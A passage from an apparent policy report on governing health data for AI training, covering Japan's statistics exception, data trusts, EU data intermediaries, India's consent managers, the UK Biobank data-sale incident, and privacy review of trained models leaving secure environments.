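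The law also doesn't require hospitals to remove names in every case. Watanabe (2026) reports in an earlier newsletter on the debates, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告*, that the government thought this would burden hospitals too much, because names are hard to remove from free text. But a hospital breaks the law if it hands over names that it could easily have deleted and that the developer plainly doesn't need. The responsible minister, a former emergency doctor, gave the example of using scans to follow the course of pancreatic cancer, which doesn't require patients' names. The commission is expected to ask for more than the Act does, such as removing or coding identifying details before training.

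Doctors also have a duty of confidentiality. The health ministry told the Diet that meeting the conditions of the exception doesn't automatically excuse a breach of that duty. Meeting them counts in the doctor's favour, but the assessment depends on the whole case. A cautious hospital may want clearer guidance before it supplies data to anyone.

#### Enforcement

The commission will be able to impose a financial penalty, called a surcharge, for the first time. According to A&O Shearman, it can do so only if the violation affects more than 1,000 people and causes significant harm, the organisation failed to take reasonable care, and it received money or another benefit for what it did. The amount corresponds to that benefit. A hospital that gave records away for nothing would apparently face no surcharge, even if the developer misused them. A hospital that was paid can't defend itself by showing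 that it believed the developer, because the government told the upper house that merely accepting the recipient's explanation is not reasonable care.

The law doesn't require advance review of projects or outside audits. Watanabe reports that the government acknowledged there is no general technique for proving that a model has completely erased someone's personal data, and chose to rely on guidelines and investigations after the fact. The lack of such a technique is a weak reason for requiring no audits at all. Without looking inside the model, an auditor could still check whether the developer deleted unnecessary names, stayed within its published description and kept the data from others.

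### The dispute over two sets of rules

Opposition members of the Diet objected that the general law would now be looser than the special law for medical data. A company needs certification under the special law to receive coded records through a producer, but from 2028 at the latest the general law could let an uncertified company receive records directly from a hospital, possibly with some names still in them. The government replied that the two laws have different purposes. It said the exception in the general law covers only statistics but applies to every sector, and that requiring certification would defeat its aim of making data easier to use.

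This reply explains why the government wanted a simple exception but doesn't answer the objection about medical records. A developer whose training counts as creating statistics may also qualify as doing medical research, and can then choose the route with fewer checks. The exception forbids some things the certified route allows, such as producing results about individual patients. But the risk of a leak depends on the records and who holds them, so it is no lower when the developer intends to produce only statistics.

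The amendment is stricter than before in one respect, because companies that process records on a hospital's behalf will have a direct legal duty not to use them for anything else. According to Watanabe, the prohibited uses include training a general model and improving the company's own product. A company that transcribes consultations in Japan therefore couldn't keep the recordings as training data unless it received them as a separate party, under the statistics exception or on some other ground. In the United States, a clause allowing the vendor to de-identify the records can be enough to permit such reuse.

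### Choosing a route for a diagnostic model

Suppose a company in Nagoya wants to train a model to find early pancreatic tumours on scans. It needs scans from 20 hospitals and each patient's later diagnosis, even if a different hospital made the diagnosis.

| | Certified producer | Statistics exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available | Now | By mid-July 2028 |
| Government approval | Producer, and the user of coded data | None |
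| Patients learn of it through | Individual notice | A published announcement |
| Patients can refuse | Yes, through the hospital | No opt-out among the conditions |
| Form of the data | Anonymised or coded | No fixed form, but without plainly unnecessary details |
| Linking a patient across hospitals | The producer does it | Doubtful |
| Use in applications for approval | The Act provides for it | Not designed for it |

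To use a certified producer, the company would first apply for certification itself, because anonymised data might lack the unusual cases it needs. It could then ask for scans already linked to later diagnoses. But the dataset would cover only hospitals that work with a producer, and their patients may include too few with early pancreatic tumours. The company could do little about this except ask the producer to recruit more hospitals.

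Under the exception, the company could approach any hospital in the country. It would have to negotiate 20 agreements and coordinate 20 announcements, and some hospitals would probably refuse because of their doctors' duty of confidentiality. The hardest part would be linking records, because Watanabe considers the exception unlikely to allow matching the same person's records across several services. If the commission adopts that view, the company could pair a scan with a diagnosis from the same hospital, but not for the man scanned in Kobe and treated in Osaka. Patients whose tumours the first hospital missed are particularly likely to be diagnosed elsewhere, so the training data would lack some of the most instructive cases.

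The certified route therefore looks better for this project, if the producers have enough scans. The exception suits a developer who wants to train a general model on many images or notes and doesn't need to follow patients between hospitals. It would also save the developer the time and cost of certification.

Hospitals may come to prefer the exception as well, since it spares them from notifying every patient and recording every refusal. The document a patient receives when he refuses covers only the supply of his records to certified producers. Unless the commission's rules or the hospital's own policy extend his refusal further, the hospital could still give his scan to a developer under the exception.

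## Data trusts and registered data intermediaries

In a *data trust*, a trustee controls data, or rights over data, and must use that control for the people the data is about. Hospitals, vendors, access bodies and Japan's certified producers decide on reuse under rules that protect patients, but none of them has to put patients' interests first. Governments and companies also use the term "data trust" for looser arrangements, so it matters what the trustee actually holds and what patients can do if it fails them.

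### What the trustee holds and owes

Trusts come from English law, where one person can hold property, such as a house or a pension fund, for the benefit of others. The founders of a data trust therefore have to put property into it. English courts have generally refused to treat information as property, so a trust of the data itself would be legally uncertain.

Contractual rights work better because a trustee can hold them. A hospital could sign a contract that lets the trustee decide who uses its scans, but this depends on the hospital's willingness to sign. In a third version, patients ask the trustee to use their data protection rights for them, for instance by requesting copies of their records or objecting to a particular use. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI collectively, defines a data trust in this third sense, as an arrangement in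 which people pool their rights of control and hand them to a trustee who is legally bound to act in their interest.

That legal bond is a *fiduciary duty*. The parties to an ordinary contract may each act in their own interest, and usually only they can enforce it. I-MED's patients weren't parties to its contract with Annalise.ai, so if Annalise.ai had broken it, the patients would have had to rely on I-MED to enforce it. A trustee must be loyal to the beneficiaries, avoid conflicts of interest, treat them impartially and account for what it does. If it sold data access cheaply to a company in which it held shares, the beneficiaries could go to court and claim the trustee's profit without proving any loss.

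### A request to train a model

For example, a trust for 60,000 people with lung disease might give its trustee a contractual right to control access to coded copies of their scans. A company could then ask to train a tumour detector on those copies.

When a company requests data, the trustee first checks the trust deed, which sets out the trustee's powers. A deed that allows research into lung disease would cover a model that detects lung tumours but not one that prices life insurance. A board member who advises the company has to stay out of the decision. The project also needs its own legal grounds under data protection law, because a trust deed doesn't supply them.

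Then the trustee has to judge whether the project is good for its members. Unlike an access body under the EHDS, it can refuse because the terms are poor. It could ask for a fee, or for free use of the finished model in the members' own hospitals. It could also require the company to test the model's weights for memorisation before taking them away, use the model only to find tumours, and delete the weights if the company breaks the contract.

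Members' interests will differ. Someone with a very rare lung disease is more likely to have their data memorised by the model than someone with a common one, and may gain less from the detector. Because the trustee owes a duty to both, it can't simply follow the majority, and might exclude the rarest cases or insist on differential privacy. The deed determines whether members can instruct the trustee or only leave the trust. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, this decides how much collective choice they have.

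### From the 2017 review to "bottom-up" trusts

Data trusts entered British policy as a way to supply AI developers with data. In October 2017 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive, reviewed the AI industry for the government and recommended data trusts to make it easier for organisations to share data. They described a data trust as a set of standard terms and procedures, not necessarily a legal entity.

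The Open Data Institute (ODI), a London non-profit, ran three government-funded pilots of data trusts, which it defined as legal structures that provide independent stewardship of data. It published its findings in April 2019. One pilot looked at sharing images that could help software recognise trafficked wildlife, another at food waste figures from the food industry, and the third at parking and energy data in the London borough of Greenwich. The ODI found plenty of interest, but the pilots were design exercises and none concerned medical records. Its legal advisers thought trust law was a poor fit and suggested contracts or companies. That seems right for these pilots, because a body serving data suppliers, data users and the public would struggle to be loyal to any of them.

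Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argued for real trusts the same year. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the trusts they proposed as legal vehicles that exercise people's data rights for them as fiduciaries. Delacroix and Lawrence called these trusts "bottom-up" because the trusts start with the people whose data is at stake. They also wanted many trusts with different terms, so that a patient could choose one that shares only with universities or one that also deals with companies, and switch later.

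An initiative that the two helped lead later funded three more pilots, including one on GP records in England. But in 2023 *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* still described the implementation of data trusts as preliminary and reported no known initiative to set one up for training data. The paper proposes a public trust that would license training data to AI developers for a share of their revenue.

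More organisations count as data trusts under looser definitions. In *Essential requirements for establishing and operating data trusts* (2020), fifteen Canadian organisations and initiatives agreed that a data trust needs a stated purpose, transparency, a governing body with defined accountabilities, and rules that can adapt. These requirements are sensible, but an organisation can meet them all without owing patients a duty of loyalty.

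#### Health data cooperatives

In a *data cooperative*, the members own the organisation and elect the people who run it, so it doesn't need trust law. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes one model based on credit unions, in which the cooperative pools members' data, analyses it and returns the value to them. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2015, lets people keep copies of their health data in personal accounts and decide study by study whether to share them. Salus Coop, in Barcelona, has written a licence that sets conditions for research on its members' data.

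Members who choose study by study have more control than they would with an opt-out, but assembling a training set this way is slow. A developer who needs 200,000 scans linked to later diagnoses won't find them in a cooperative of this kind.

### The EU's two kinds of registered organisation

Most continental European countries have no close equivalent of the English trust, and the EU chose regulation instead. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers two kinds of organisation.

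A *data intermediation service* connects people or companies that have data with those who want to use it. Privacy-Web, a Dutch privacy site, gives the example of a marketplace where companies sell each other datasets. The category also includes data cooperatives and services for individuals. The European Commission explains that an intermediary may charge for its service but can't sell the data for its own profit or use it to develop a product. For example, it may pass medical scans to a developer but may not train its own model on them. It must run the service through a separate legal entity, and its prices can't depend on whether a client buys its other services. When it serves individuals, it must act in their best interest, which is the closest the Data Governance Act comes to a fiduciary duty.

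A *data altruism organisation* collects data that people give without reward for purposes such as healthcare or research. It must be a non-profit and independent of any for-profit business. It can't use the data for purposes the donors didn't agree to, or attract donations with misleading marketing. The national authority investigates complaints about both data altruism organisations and data intermediaries. The Austrian Federal Chancellery's *Data governance* describes this role for Austria.

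In May 2026, the EU register listed 33 data intermediation services in eight countries. France and the Netherlands had 22 of them, including Health DataTrust in France and Health-RI in the Netherlands. The separate register of data altruism organisations has only a handful of entries. Germany had no registered intermediary, and its implementing law came into force only on 19 May, when the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the country's network regulator, took over enforcement. By August, according to Cullen International's *Competent authorities for EU data rules* (2026), 19 of the 21 member states surveyed had named all their authorities, while the Czech Republic and Slovakia had not.

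#### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a shorter version of it into the Data Act. The details below come from the Council of the EU's June 2026 compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| | Data Governance Act | June 2026 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registering as an intermediary | Compulsory for anyone offering the service | Voluntary, in return for an official label |
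| Other business activities | In a separate legal entity | In a functionally separate unit, with an exemption for small firms |
| Using clients' data for its own products | Forbidden | Forbidden for registered intermediaries |
| Acting in individuals' best interest | Required | Required of registered intermediaries |
| Data altruism | EU rulebook, standard consent form and national policies | All three dropped |

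According to the draft, the present rules are too strict for intermediaries to find a sustainable business model. That is plausible given only 33 registrations in more than two years, although delays among national regulators probably also kept the number low. EDRi (2026) objects that the wider reform favours companies that hold data over public oversight and individual rights, citing the lighter regime for intermediaries as one reason.

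The change to voluntary registration matters most for patients. A broker that wanted to collect patients' records and train its own model on them could do so without separating the two businesses if it gave up registration and the label. The GDPR would still apply. Patients who knew to look for the label could more easily trust a registered intermediary.

Even a registered intermediary falls short of being a trustee. The draft requires it to inform and, where appropriate, advise people before they consent, so the patient still makes each decision. Under the draft, the new chapter also creates no legal basis for processing personal data. The wording may change, because two parliamentary committees have drafted their own rules on intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament is expected to settle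 its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

### India's consent managers

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act provides for *consent managers*, registered companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. The rules published in November 2025 require a consent manager to act in a fiduciary capacity towards the individual and to avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations that want the data. It must also have a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, be unable to read the data that passes through it, and keep its records for at least seven years. The registration rules took effect only in November 2026, so consent managers have no track record yet.

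A consent manager's duty is narrower than a trustee's because it transmits decisions and doesn't make them. It can't bargain over a model's weights, and a patient who receives 40 requests has to answer each one. If the organisations asking for data pay for the service, the consent manager has a reason to make agreeing easy, whatever its formal duties. Darapaneni and colleagues treat the consent manager as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested parties to the intended result.

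The Indian technology think tank iSPIRT has proposed a separate framework for training on large datasets, part of what it calls the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture. The data provider and the developer sign an electronic contract. The provider encrypts de-identified records, which only a sealed computing environment running the agreed code can decrypt. The developer trains with differential privacy, and the contract sets a "privacy budget" that training runs use up. Few proposals for sharing health data put a numerical limit on what a model may learn about one person. No Indian law requires developers to use the framework.

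### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. They gave samples and agreed to let it follow their health records for research. Scientists from universities and companies around the world apply for access and sign a contract. Participants can withdraw, but they can't sue the charity's directors for disloyalty as beneficiaries could sue a trustee, because the directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. UK Biobank would probably meet the Canadian requirements for a data trust, but not the fiduciary definition.

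#### Who gets access

In November 2023 the *Observer* reported that UK Biobank had given data to companies working for the insurance industry, although early publicity had said insurers would have no access. UK Biobank replied that it had shared only de-identified data for health research, which participants had agreed to. A trustee would also have had to consider whether sharing the data benefited the participants.

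GP records have caused a longer dispute. Participants consented to UK Biobank linking their medical records, but GPs are responsible for the records in their practices, and many were reluctant to release them. In 2025 the government and NHS England agreed with UK Biobank that researchers couldn't use GP data on its platform until the platform had a system for checking what they took out.

#### Data for sale

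That condition turned out to be wise. Until 2024, approved researchers could download UK Biobank's coded records and had to delete them when their project ended. Some researchers published records by mistake. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking it to remove data. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants.

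On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. According to a report by UK Biobank's oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026), staff found more than 160 listings, most of which offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer individual records, one of them for all 500,000 participants. In two cases, the hospital running the project said that someone outside it had used a registered researcher's account. It is still unclear how the third seller got the data. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. The committee cautions that it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and had little chance to verify it.

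The sellers exploited a gap in the platform. Since August 2024 UK Biobank had blocked downloads of its original files, but researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether these files contained individual records. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the records and then exported them, which its rules forbade. An automated check on exports was still out to tender.

UK Biobank banned four hospitals, closed the platform to all researchers and began writing to about 425,000 participants. By 22 May it had received about 1,700 calls and emails about the incident, and few participants had asked to withdraw. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported on 13 November that an independent security company had approved the platform. The platform was still closed, pending permission from the government and the bodies that control the health records. Reopening it won't recover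 the copies that researchers downloaded before 2024, so the committee wants to have them deleted and to audit the results.

A trustee's duty of loyalty might have given participants a way to challenge UK Biobank's own decision to run the platform for 20 months after the download ban without checking what left it. The duty wouldn't have stopped anyone from borrowing a colleague's password.

### Objections to data trusts

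Patients may be unable to transfer their data protection rights to a trustee. According to the recitals of the Data Governance Act, these rights are personal and people cannot waive them. A trustee can act as the patient's agent, much as a solicitor does when requesting a client's medical file, but the patient can withdraw that authority at any time.

The rights may also be too weak for a trust to build a dataset with them. The GDPR's right to move data to another organisation applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, and hospitals usually rely on other legal grounds. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues argue in *Data Portability Revisited* (2025) that such rights still mainly serve the companies that hold the data. Patients could instead request copies and pass them on, which will become easier when the EHDS lets them download core parts of their records. For now, a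 trust built on a contract with a hospital is more practical, although it gives the hospital a say in the terms.

A data trust that people have to join can be expensive and attract few members. UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people to recruit half a million participants, and it depends on large research funders. Its participants were healthier than the general population, and such a trust would have the same bias. A hospital could reduce the problem by giving a trustee control over its existing records and letting patients object.

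Small trusts can have bargaining power. If a trust's 3,000 members make up most of a country's cases of a rare disease, a developer who wants to train a model for that disease can't easily get the data elsewhere. Data trusts therefore look most promising for patient groups like this one, which often already have an organisation and a strong interest in the research.

A trustee would have to understand medicine, contract law and tests for memorisation. It could hire specialists, and access bodies need the same skills. But expertise doesn't guarantee prompt action. UK Biobank's information governance committee included a former national security adviser and a former head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, yet the charity admitted it had been too slow to police how researchers used the data.

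Suing a trustee to enforce the trust's terms is slow and expensive, and the trust usually has more money for lawyers than any member. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) raises this objection and proposes relying on members' freedom to leave, since a trust that breaks its promises would lose its data and its bargaining power. This works for future projects, but leaving doesn't remove the influence of a member's scan from a model already trained on it. Requiring the trust to announce each training request in advance and give members time to object would protect them better.

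## Secure environments and the release of trained models

UK Biobank believes that the people who offered its data for sale exported it from the platform as research results, which nobody checked. Under the EHDS, anyone with a data permit must work in a *secure processing environment*, a controlled system where they can analyse records but can't take them out. A public body must check what leaves, which specialists call a *release review* or an *airlock*. Reviewers have long experience with tables and graphs, but an AI developer will want to take out a trained model.

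### What Article 73 requires

Article 73 of the EHDS contains the rules for these environments. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026), in *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, analyse it line by line for TEHDAS2, the EU-funded project that also advised access bodies on permitted purposes. Their specification isn't binding, but they wrote it to inform the technical rules that the Commission must adopt by March 2027. The main requirements are:

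- Only people named in the permit may enter, each with their own login, and they may see only the data that the permit covers.
- Only a limited number of identifiable people may add, change or delete data.
- The environment must have up-to-date protection against unauthorised reading, copying and removal.
- Logs must show who entered and what they did, for as long as auditors need them. Access logs must go back at least a year.
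- The access body must review download requests, so that users take out only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics.
- The access body must arrange regular audits, some of them by outsiders, and correct any weaknesses.

Lehväslaiho and colleagues object to logging every action, a dispute that matters mainly for later audits.

Another organisation, such as a national computing centre, may run the environment, but the access body remains responsible for reviewing downloads. Access body staff also use these environments to combine records from several hospitals. Because they have to deliver the finished dataset, they can move it out of the environment. The download review therefore applies to permit holders, such as AI developers, and not to these staff.

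### A training run from login to download request

Suppose the Lyon company from the earlier example has its permit to train a tumour detector on chest scans from 200,000 patients. Its data scientists log in to a remote desktop with no open internet connection. They bring in their own code, and perhaps a model that someone else has trained on other images, after the operator has checked the files for security. The access body supplies the scans and the later diagnoses.

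Datasets of this size can strain the infrastructure. Finland's earlier transfer systems accepted files of up to 4 gigabytes. A newer service for large datasets can move at least a terabyte at once, and Findata keeps an older one for smaller transfers. Training also needs more computing power than a remote desktop has. CSC, Finland's national computing centre, has been testing a link between its secure desktop and a supercomputer. The system copies the data to one machine and cuts off all access to it while the program runs. It then encrypts the results, returns them to the project and wipes the machine.

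During the project, the data scientists will want to take out smaller files, such as a table of error rates or a graph for a meeting. In Finland, researchers submit these files through a tool called Portti, and Findata checks them within five working days. If Findata finds a problem, it sends instructions for correcting the file.

Finally, the company asks to take out the model's weights, say 50 million of them in a file of about 200 megabytes. Article 73 doesn't mention models, and it allows users to download only "non-personal electronic health data". Rak (2024), in *Anonymisation, Pseudonymisation and Secure Processing Environments*, criticised that category as poorly defined shortly before the regulation became law. On any sensible reading, though, weights that contain personal data have to stay in the secure environment. The reviewer has to decide whether the file reveals anything about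 any of the 200,000 patients.

### Why checks for tables don't work on models

A reviewer checking a table mainly looks at how many people each number describes. If a table shows one lung cancer patient under 30 in a small district, the reviewer can ask the researcher to merge that cell with others. A practitioners' handbook gives such rules for tables, graphs and regression results. It doesn't cover machine learning, according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Swedish research institute RISE.

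*Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (DARE UK, 2022), from the British GRAIMATTER project on releasing models from secure environments, explains why the rules for checking statistics don't carry over to trained models. A model can contain 50 million numbers, too many for a person to read. These numbers also don't usually describe identifiable groups of people, so a checker has no group to count.

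Counting the people in each group does not always show whether a model could identify someone. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a careful reviewer can check that no branch ends with just one person. But many models combine hundreds of trees, and the combined answers of several trees can single out one person even when every branch contains many people. Some other methods, such as nearest neighbours, keep training records inside the model because they make predictions by comparing new patients with old ones.

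The size of the model file can rule out a copy of the whole dataset, but not copies of individual scans. If each of the Lyon company's scans takes up 10 megabytes, the dataset is 10,000 times larger than the model, yet the file would still have room for 20 complete scans. A dishonest researcher could also hide records among the weights, which is why DARE UK recommends that staff inspect the training code as well.

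Attackers can also learn about people in a model's training data by querying the model. In one of DARE UK's demonstrations, an attacker knows that a member of parliament is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. The attacker queries a model trained on data that includes the politician's record and finds that the politician is probably overweight and has slightly high blood pressure. Each answer looks like an ordinary prediction, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would see nothing wrong.

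In 2022, the GRAIMATTER team found no example of a real data breach through a trained model, though it found many from other sources. It thought this was because such models were still in early use, particularly with health data. The team had earlier interviewed staff at 14 secure environments in the UK and six abroad, and none of the environments had a mature process for checking models.

### The limits of checking every output

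Even without models, reviewers will have many files to check. Lehväslaiho and colleagues expect researchers to export intermediate results as well as final ones, often in large numbers. Some are easy to judge, such as code or totals from a large register, and software can catch the most obvious mistakes. But Lehväslaiho and colleagues consider it impossible to verify that a complex mix of data types is anonymous. An access body would need experts in every field of health research, who would need a long time to work out what each file might reveal.

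One proposal is for access bodies to concentrate on training researchers to anonymise their own results, with automated feedback, and to keep a copy of everything that leaves the secure environment. Staff could then examine the stored files more thoroughly if a security concern arose.

This approach would suit frequent exports of graphs, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 73, which requires a review that prevents personal data from leaving the secure environment. It also suits models badly, because a stored copy would show what the developer had taken, but the access body couldn't get the weights back from everyone who had received them. Most projects will probably release a model only a few times, so access bodies could leave much of the routine checking to software and reserve their experts for models.

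### When a model counts as anonymous

Under the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion, a model is treated as free of personal data only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in its training data, from its weights or through queries, is insignificant. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL, explains how developers should apply this test. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data always contains personal data. For any other model, the developer has to consider everyone who might obtain it, including people who shouldn't have access.

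CNIL expects developers to attack their own models in most cases before they call them anonymous. Warning signs include:

- names, faces or exact birth dates in the training data
- rare or duplicated records
- a large number of weights for the amount of data
- signs that the model fits its training data too closely
- training without differential privacy

A model without these signs may still be unsafe. In one of CNIL's examples, a model predicts lung cancer risk from air pollution, and some areas have only a few patients in the training data. An attacker might be able to tell from the model's scores whether those patients have cancer, so rare records are enough to make testing necessary.

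#### The three criteria of the draft guidelines

In July 2026 the board proposed a more general test in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover datasets as well as models. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ. The draft has three criteria:

- **No record isolation.** The data contains no unique combination of values that relates to one person.
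- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the data with other information about the same person.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is both "specific" and "meaningful". A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and it must depend on the data and not on general knowledge or facts about the wider population.

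Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further.

The third criterion matters most for models. Suppose the Lyon company's model has learned that nodules of a certain shape often turn out to be cancer. A doctor uses it on a new patient and concludes that she is at risk. This conclusion concerns her health, but it comes from a general pattern, so it doesn't make the model personal data. Now suppose someone has an old scan of a woman whose record was in the training data. The scan shows no clear sign of cancer, but the model confidently predicts it because it has memorised her later diagnosis, so this conclusion depends on her record.

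The board suggests that the organisation can tell these cases apart by producing the data with and without the person's records and checking whether the conclusion is possible only with them. For a model, that means training it again without her records. Doing this for each of 200,000 people is impractical, so testers usually rely on membership inference instead.

Under the board's standard, an attack can count as successful if it works against one person, so good average results wouldn't excuse exposing a patient with a rare malformation. A contract that forbids the recipient to identify patients can support technical protection but can't replace it. The board also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try.

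#### Who receives the model

Whether data is anonymous can depend on who receives it. Under the board's *contextual approach*, the organisation examines what each relevant recipient could realistically do to identify people, including with information from others. Under the *simplified approach*, it ignores differences between recipients and assumes that someone will be able to use any realistic method of identifying people. It may then treat anonymous data as personal, but it is less likely to miss a risk.

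If the Lyon company gives its model to one hospital with strong security, the contextual approach may be enough. If it publishes the weights, the simplified approach is the natural choice, according to Brännvall and colleagues. A product sold to many hospitals falls between these two cases. If a hospital is reasonably likely to pass the model on to someone who might be able to identify patients, the model counts as personal data for that transfer, and indirectly for the hospital too.

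Developers may also argue that a model trained on anonymous data must itself be anonymous. Brännvall and colleagues accept this only if the recipient has no information or means beyond those available to the people inside the environment. The argument wouldn't help the Lyon company if it trained on pseudonymised scans, because those scans were never anonymous. The release review would then be the only check on whether the company's output was anonymous.

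### Releasing the weights or only the answers

A developer can hand over a trained model's weights or keep them on its own server and let users send queries. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the draft guidelines don't explain how to apply the test in each case.

Anyone with a model's weights can run as many queries as they like and study its internals, and the developer can't take back the copies. A developer that instead offers a *query service* can check who the users are, limit their queries, return only a label such as "suspicious", and close the service if someone discovers a new attack.

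These limits reduce the risk without removing it. Attacks that use only the model's predicted labels can still succeed, and users can get around a limit by opening more accounts. Brännvall and colleagues mention an AI company that detected about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which together exchanged more than 16 million messages with its model. The accounts were used to copy the model's abilities, but the same method would work for extracting patients' data. Users also keep the answers they have already received.

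Access to a model's weights doesn't make every attack stronger. The best-established membership inference attacks use only the model's outputs, so a similar test can serve whether developers release the weights or only let people query the model. But in some experiments, researchers have reconstructed a significant part of the training data from the weights, so releasing them may be unsafe even if the model passes a membership test.

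The EHDS appears to leave little room for a query service based on a model that fails the anonymity test. The developer couldn't take the weights out to run the service elsewhere. Running it inside the environment would also be difficult, because only people named in the permit may enter, and the access body would have to review the answers before they left. These restrictions would make the service unworkable for a radiologist waiting for a result. For a clinical product, the developer would probably have to retrain the model with stronger protection until it passed the test.

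### Evidence for the reviewer

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish between formal, empirical and indirect evidence that a model protects the people in its training data.

*Formal evidence* is a mathematical guarantee, usually from differential privacy. It holds against any attacker, including one using a method not yet invented, so it is especially valuable for weights that the developer can't recall. However, a strict limit on privacy loss often makes a large model's predictions too imprecise, so developers choose a looser one. The draft guidelines don't mention differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said how strict the limit should be. An access body could therefore receive a developer's figure and have no official standard to compare it with.

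*Empirical evidence* comes from attacking the model. A successful attack shows that the model reveals information, unless the success is due to chance or a flawed test. A failed attack doesn't rule this out, because the test may have been too weak. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want testers to validate their methods on cases where they already know the answer.

*Indirect evidence* includes the training documentation and comparisons of the model's performance on the patients it was trained on and on new patients. It takes little effort to gather and is sometimes all the reviewer has. It may be enough to support releasing a formula with a handful of coefficients fitted to several thousand patients, but it would be weak support for releasing a model with 50 million weights.

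Reviewers can combine the three, for example by starting with the documentation, approving simple models and running attacks on the rest. If the developer used differential privacy, the guarantee sets an upper limit on what the model can reveal, and a sound test shows how much an attacker can actually get.

The best time to test a model is before it leaves the secure environment, while the original data is still there. The tester needs records from comparable patients that the developer didn't use, and the fairest way to get them is to set some aside at random before training begins. After the permit expires and the data is gone, nobody can repeat the test without rebuilding the dataset.

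### What reviewers ask for now

Findata asks applicants to fill in a questionnaire before a model can leave the secure environment. According to Brännvall and colleagues, it covers how the applicant built the model and what it is for, and attack testing is one question among many. Findata decides whether the results are anonymous, but it depends heavily on what the developer reports, which is mostly indirect evidence.

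The GRAIMATTER recommendations give more of the work to the staff who run the environment. Researchers should discuss the risks with these staff before the project starts and describe the planned protection in their applications to the data controller and the ethics committee. Members of the public should take part in these decisions. The staff should then set aside some data that the researchers never see.

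When the researchers ask to release the model, staff check its size, file type and training code, and run it on the reserved data to confirm that it behaves as described. They also test it with attacks, and shouldn't judge the results by averages alone. They should refuse to release a model that exceeds the risk limits agreed with the data controller. DARE UK recommends that researchers pay for this work and that a public register of data uses include the released model. It doesn't expect every environment to adopt every recommendation.

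The SACRO-ML software tools automate some of these checks. Before training, they warn researchers about settings that are likely to expose patients. After training, they attack the model to find out whether someone could recognise training records or guess missing details about a patient. The results help staff decide whether to release the model, but the software doesn't set the acceptable level of risk.

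HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes the procedure at a research environment at the University of Dundee, which led GRAIMATTER. Researchers may have to fill in a form about their AI plans at the start of a project. When they want to take a model out, an expert with full access to the weights runs test attacks on it, drawing on SACRO and GRAIMATTER, and reports the risk in numbers. The environment can refuse to release the model. It also checks models brought in and may require evidence that they contain no hidden data. Moving a model between two projects inside the environment counts as both an export and an import.

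| | What the developer provides | Attack tests | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Findata | Questionnaire about the model and its intended use | One question among many | Findata |
| GRAIMATTER recommendations | Protection plan, description of the model's inputs, training code | Staff run them, with data the developer has never seen | Staff, within limits agreed with the data controller |
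| HIC in Dundee | AI form, model statistics, answers to questions | HIC's expert runs them with full access to the model | HIC |

The British approach seems a better basis for the EHDS than a questionnaire alone, because the developer has an interest in the result. But this approach requires specialists whom many access bodies don't yet have. DARE UK suggests that several environments share a group of experts, and smaller EU countries could do the same.

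### Training across several environments

The Lyon company may also need scans from Portugal and Finland. With *federated learning*, it could train the model without bringing the scans together. Each country's environment trains a copy on its own patients' scans and sends the changes in the weights to a central server. The server combines the changes and returns the updated model for another round.

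The scans stay in their countries, but the changes in the weights are sent out, and attackers have used such changes to reconstruct training data. Brännvall and colleagues treat the exchanges as repeated releases of a model. With encryption, the server can learn the sum of the changes without seeing each country's contribution. This works poorly with only two participants, because either can subtract its own contribution from the sum to find the other's.

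Sweden's data protection authority examined a federated learning project between two healthcare providers. It couldn't rule out, under that project's conditions, that each provider would gain access to the other's personal data through the shared model. It added that this finding doesn't apply to every form of federated learning. In the EHDS, an access body would probably have to assess the exchanges between countries as well as the finished model.

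### Foresight

England has already had a dispute over a large model that was meant to stay inside its secure environment. In May 2025, researchers from University College London and King's College London announced that they were training a model called Foresight in NHS England's Secure Data Environment. They used coded records of about 57 million people, roughly the whole population of England. The records contained some ten billion events, such as hospital admissions and vaccinations, from late 2018 to the end of 2023. The team started from Llama 2, a language model released by Meta, and trained it to predict the next event in a patient's history.

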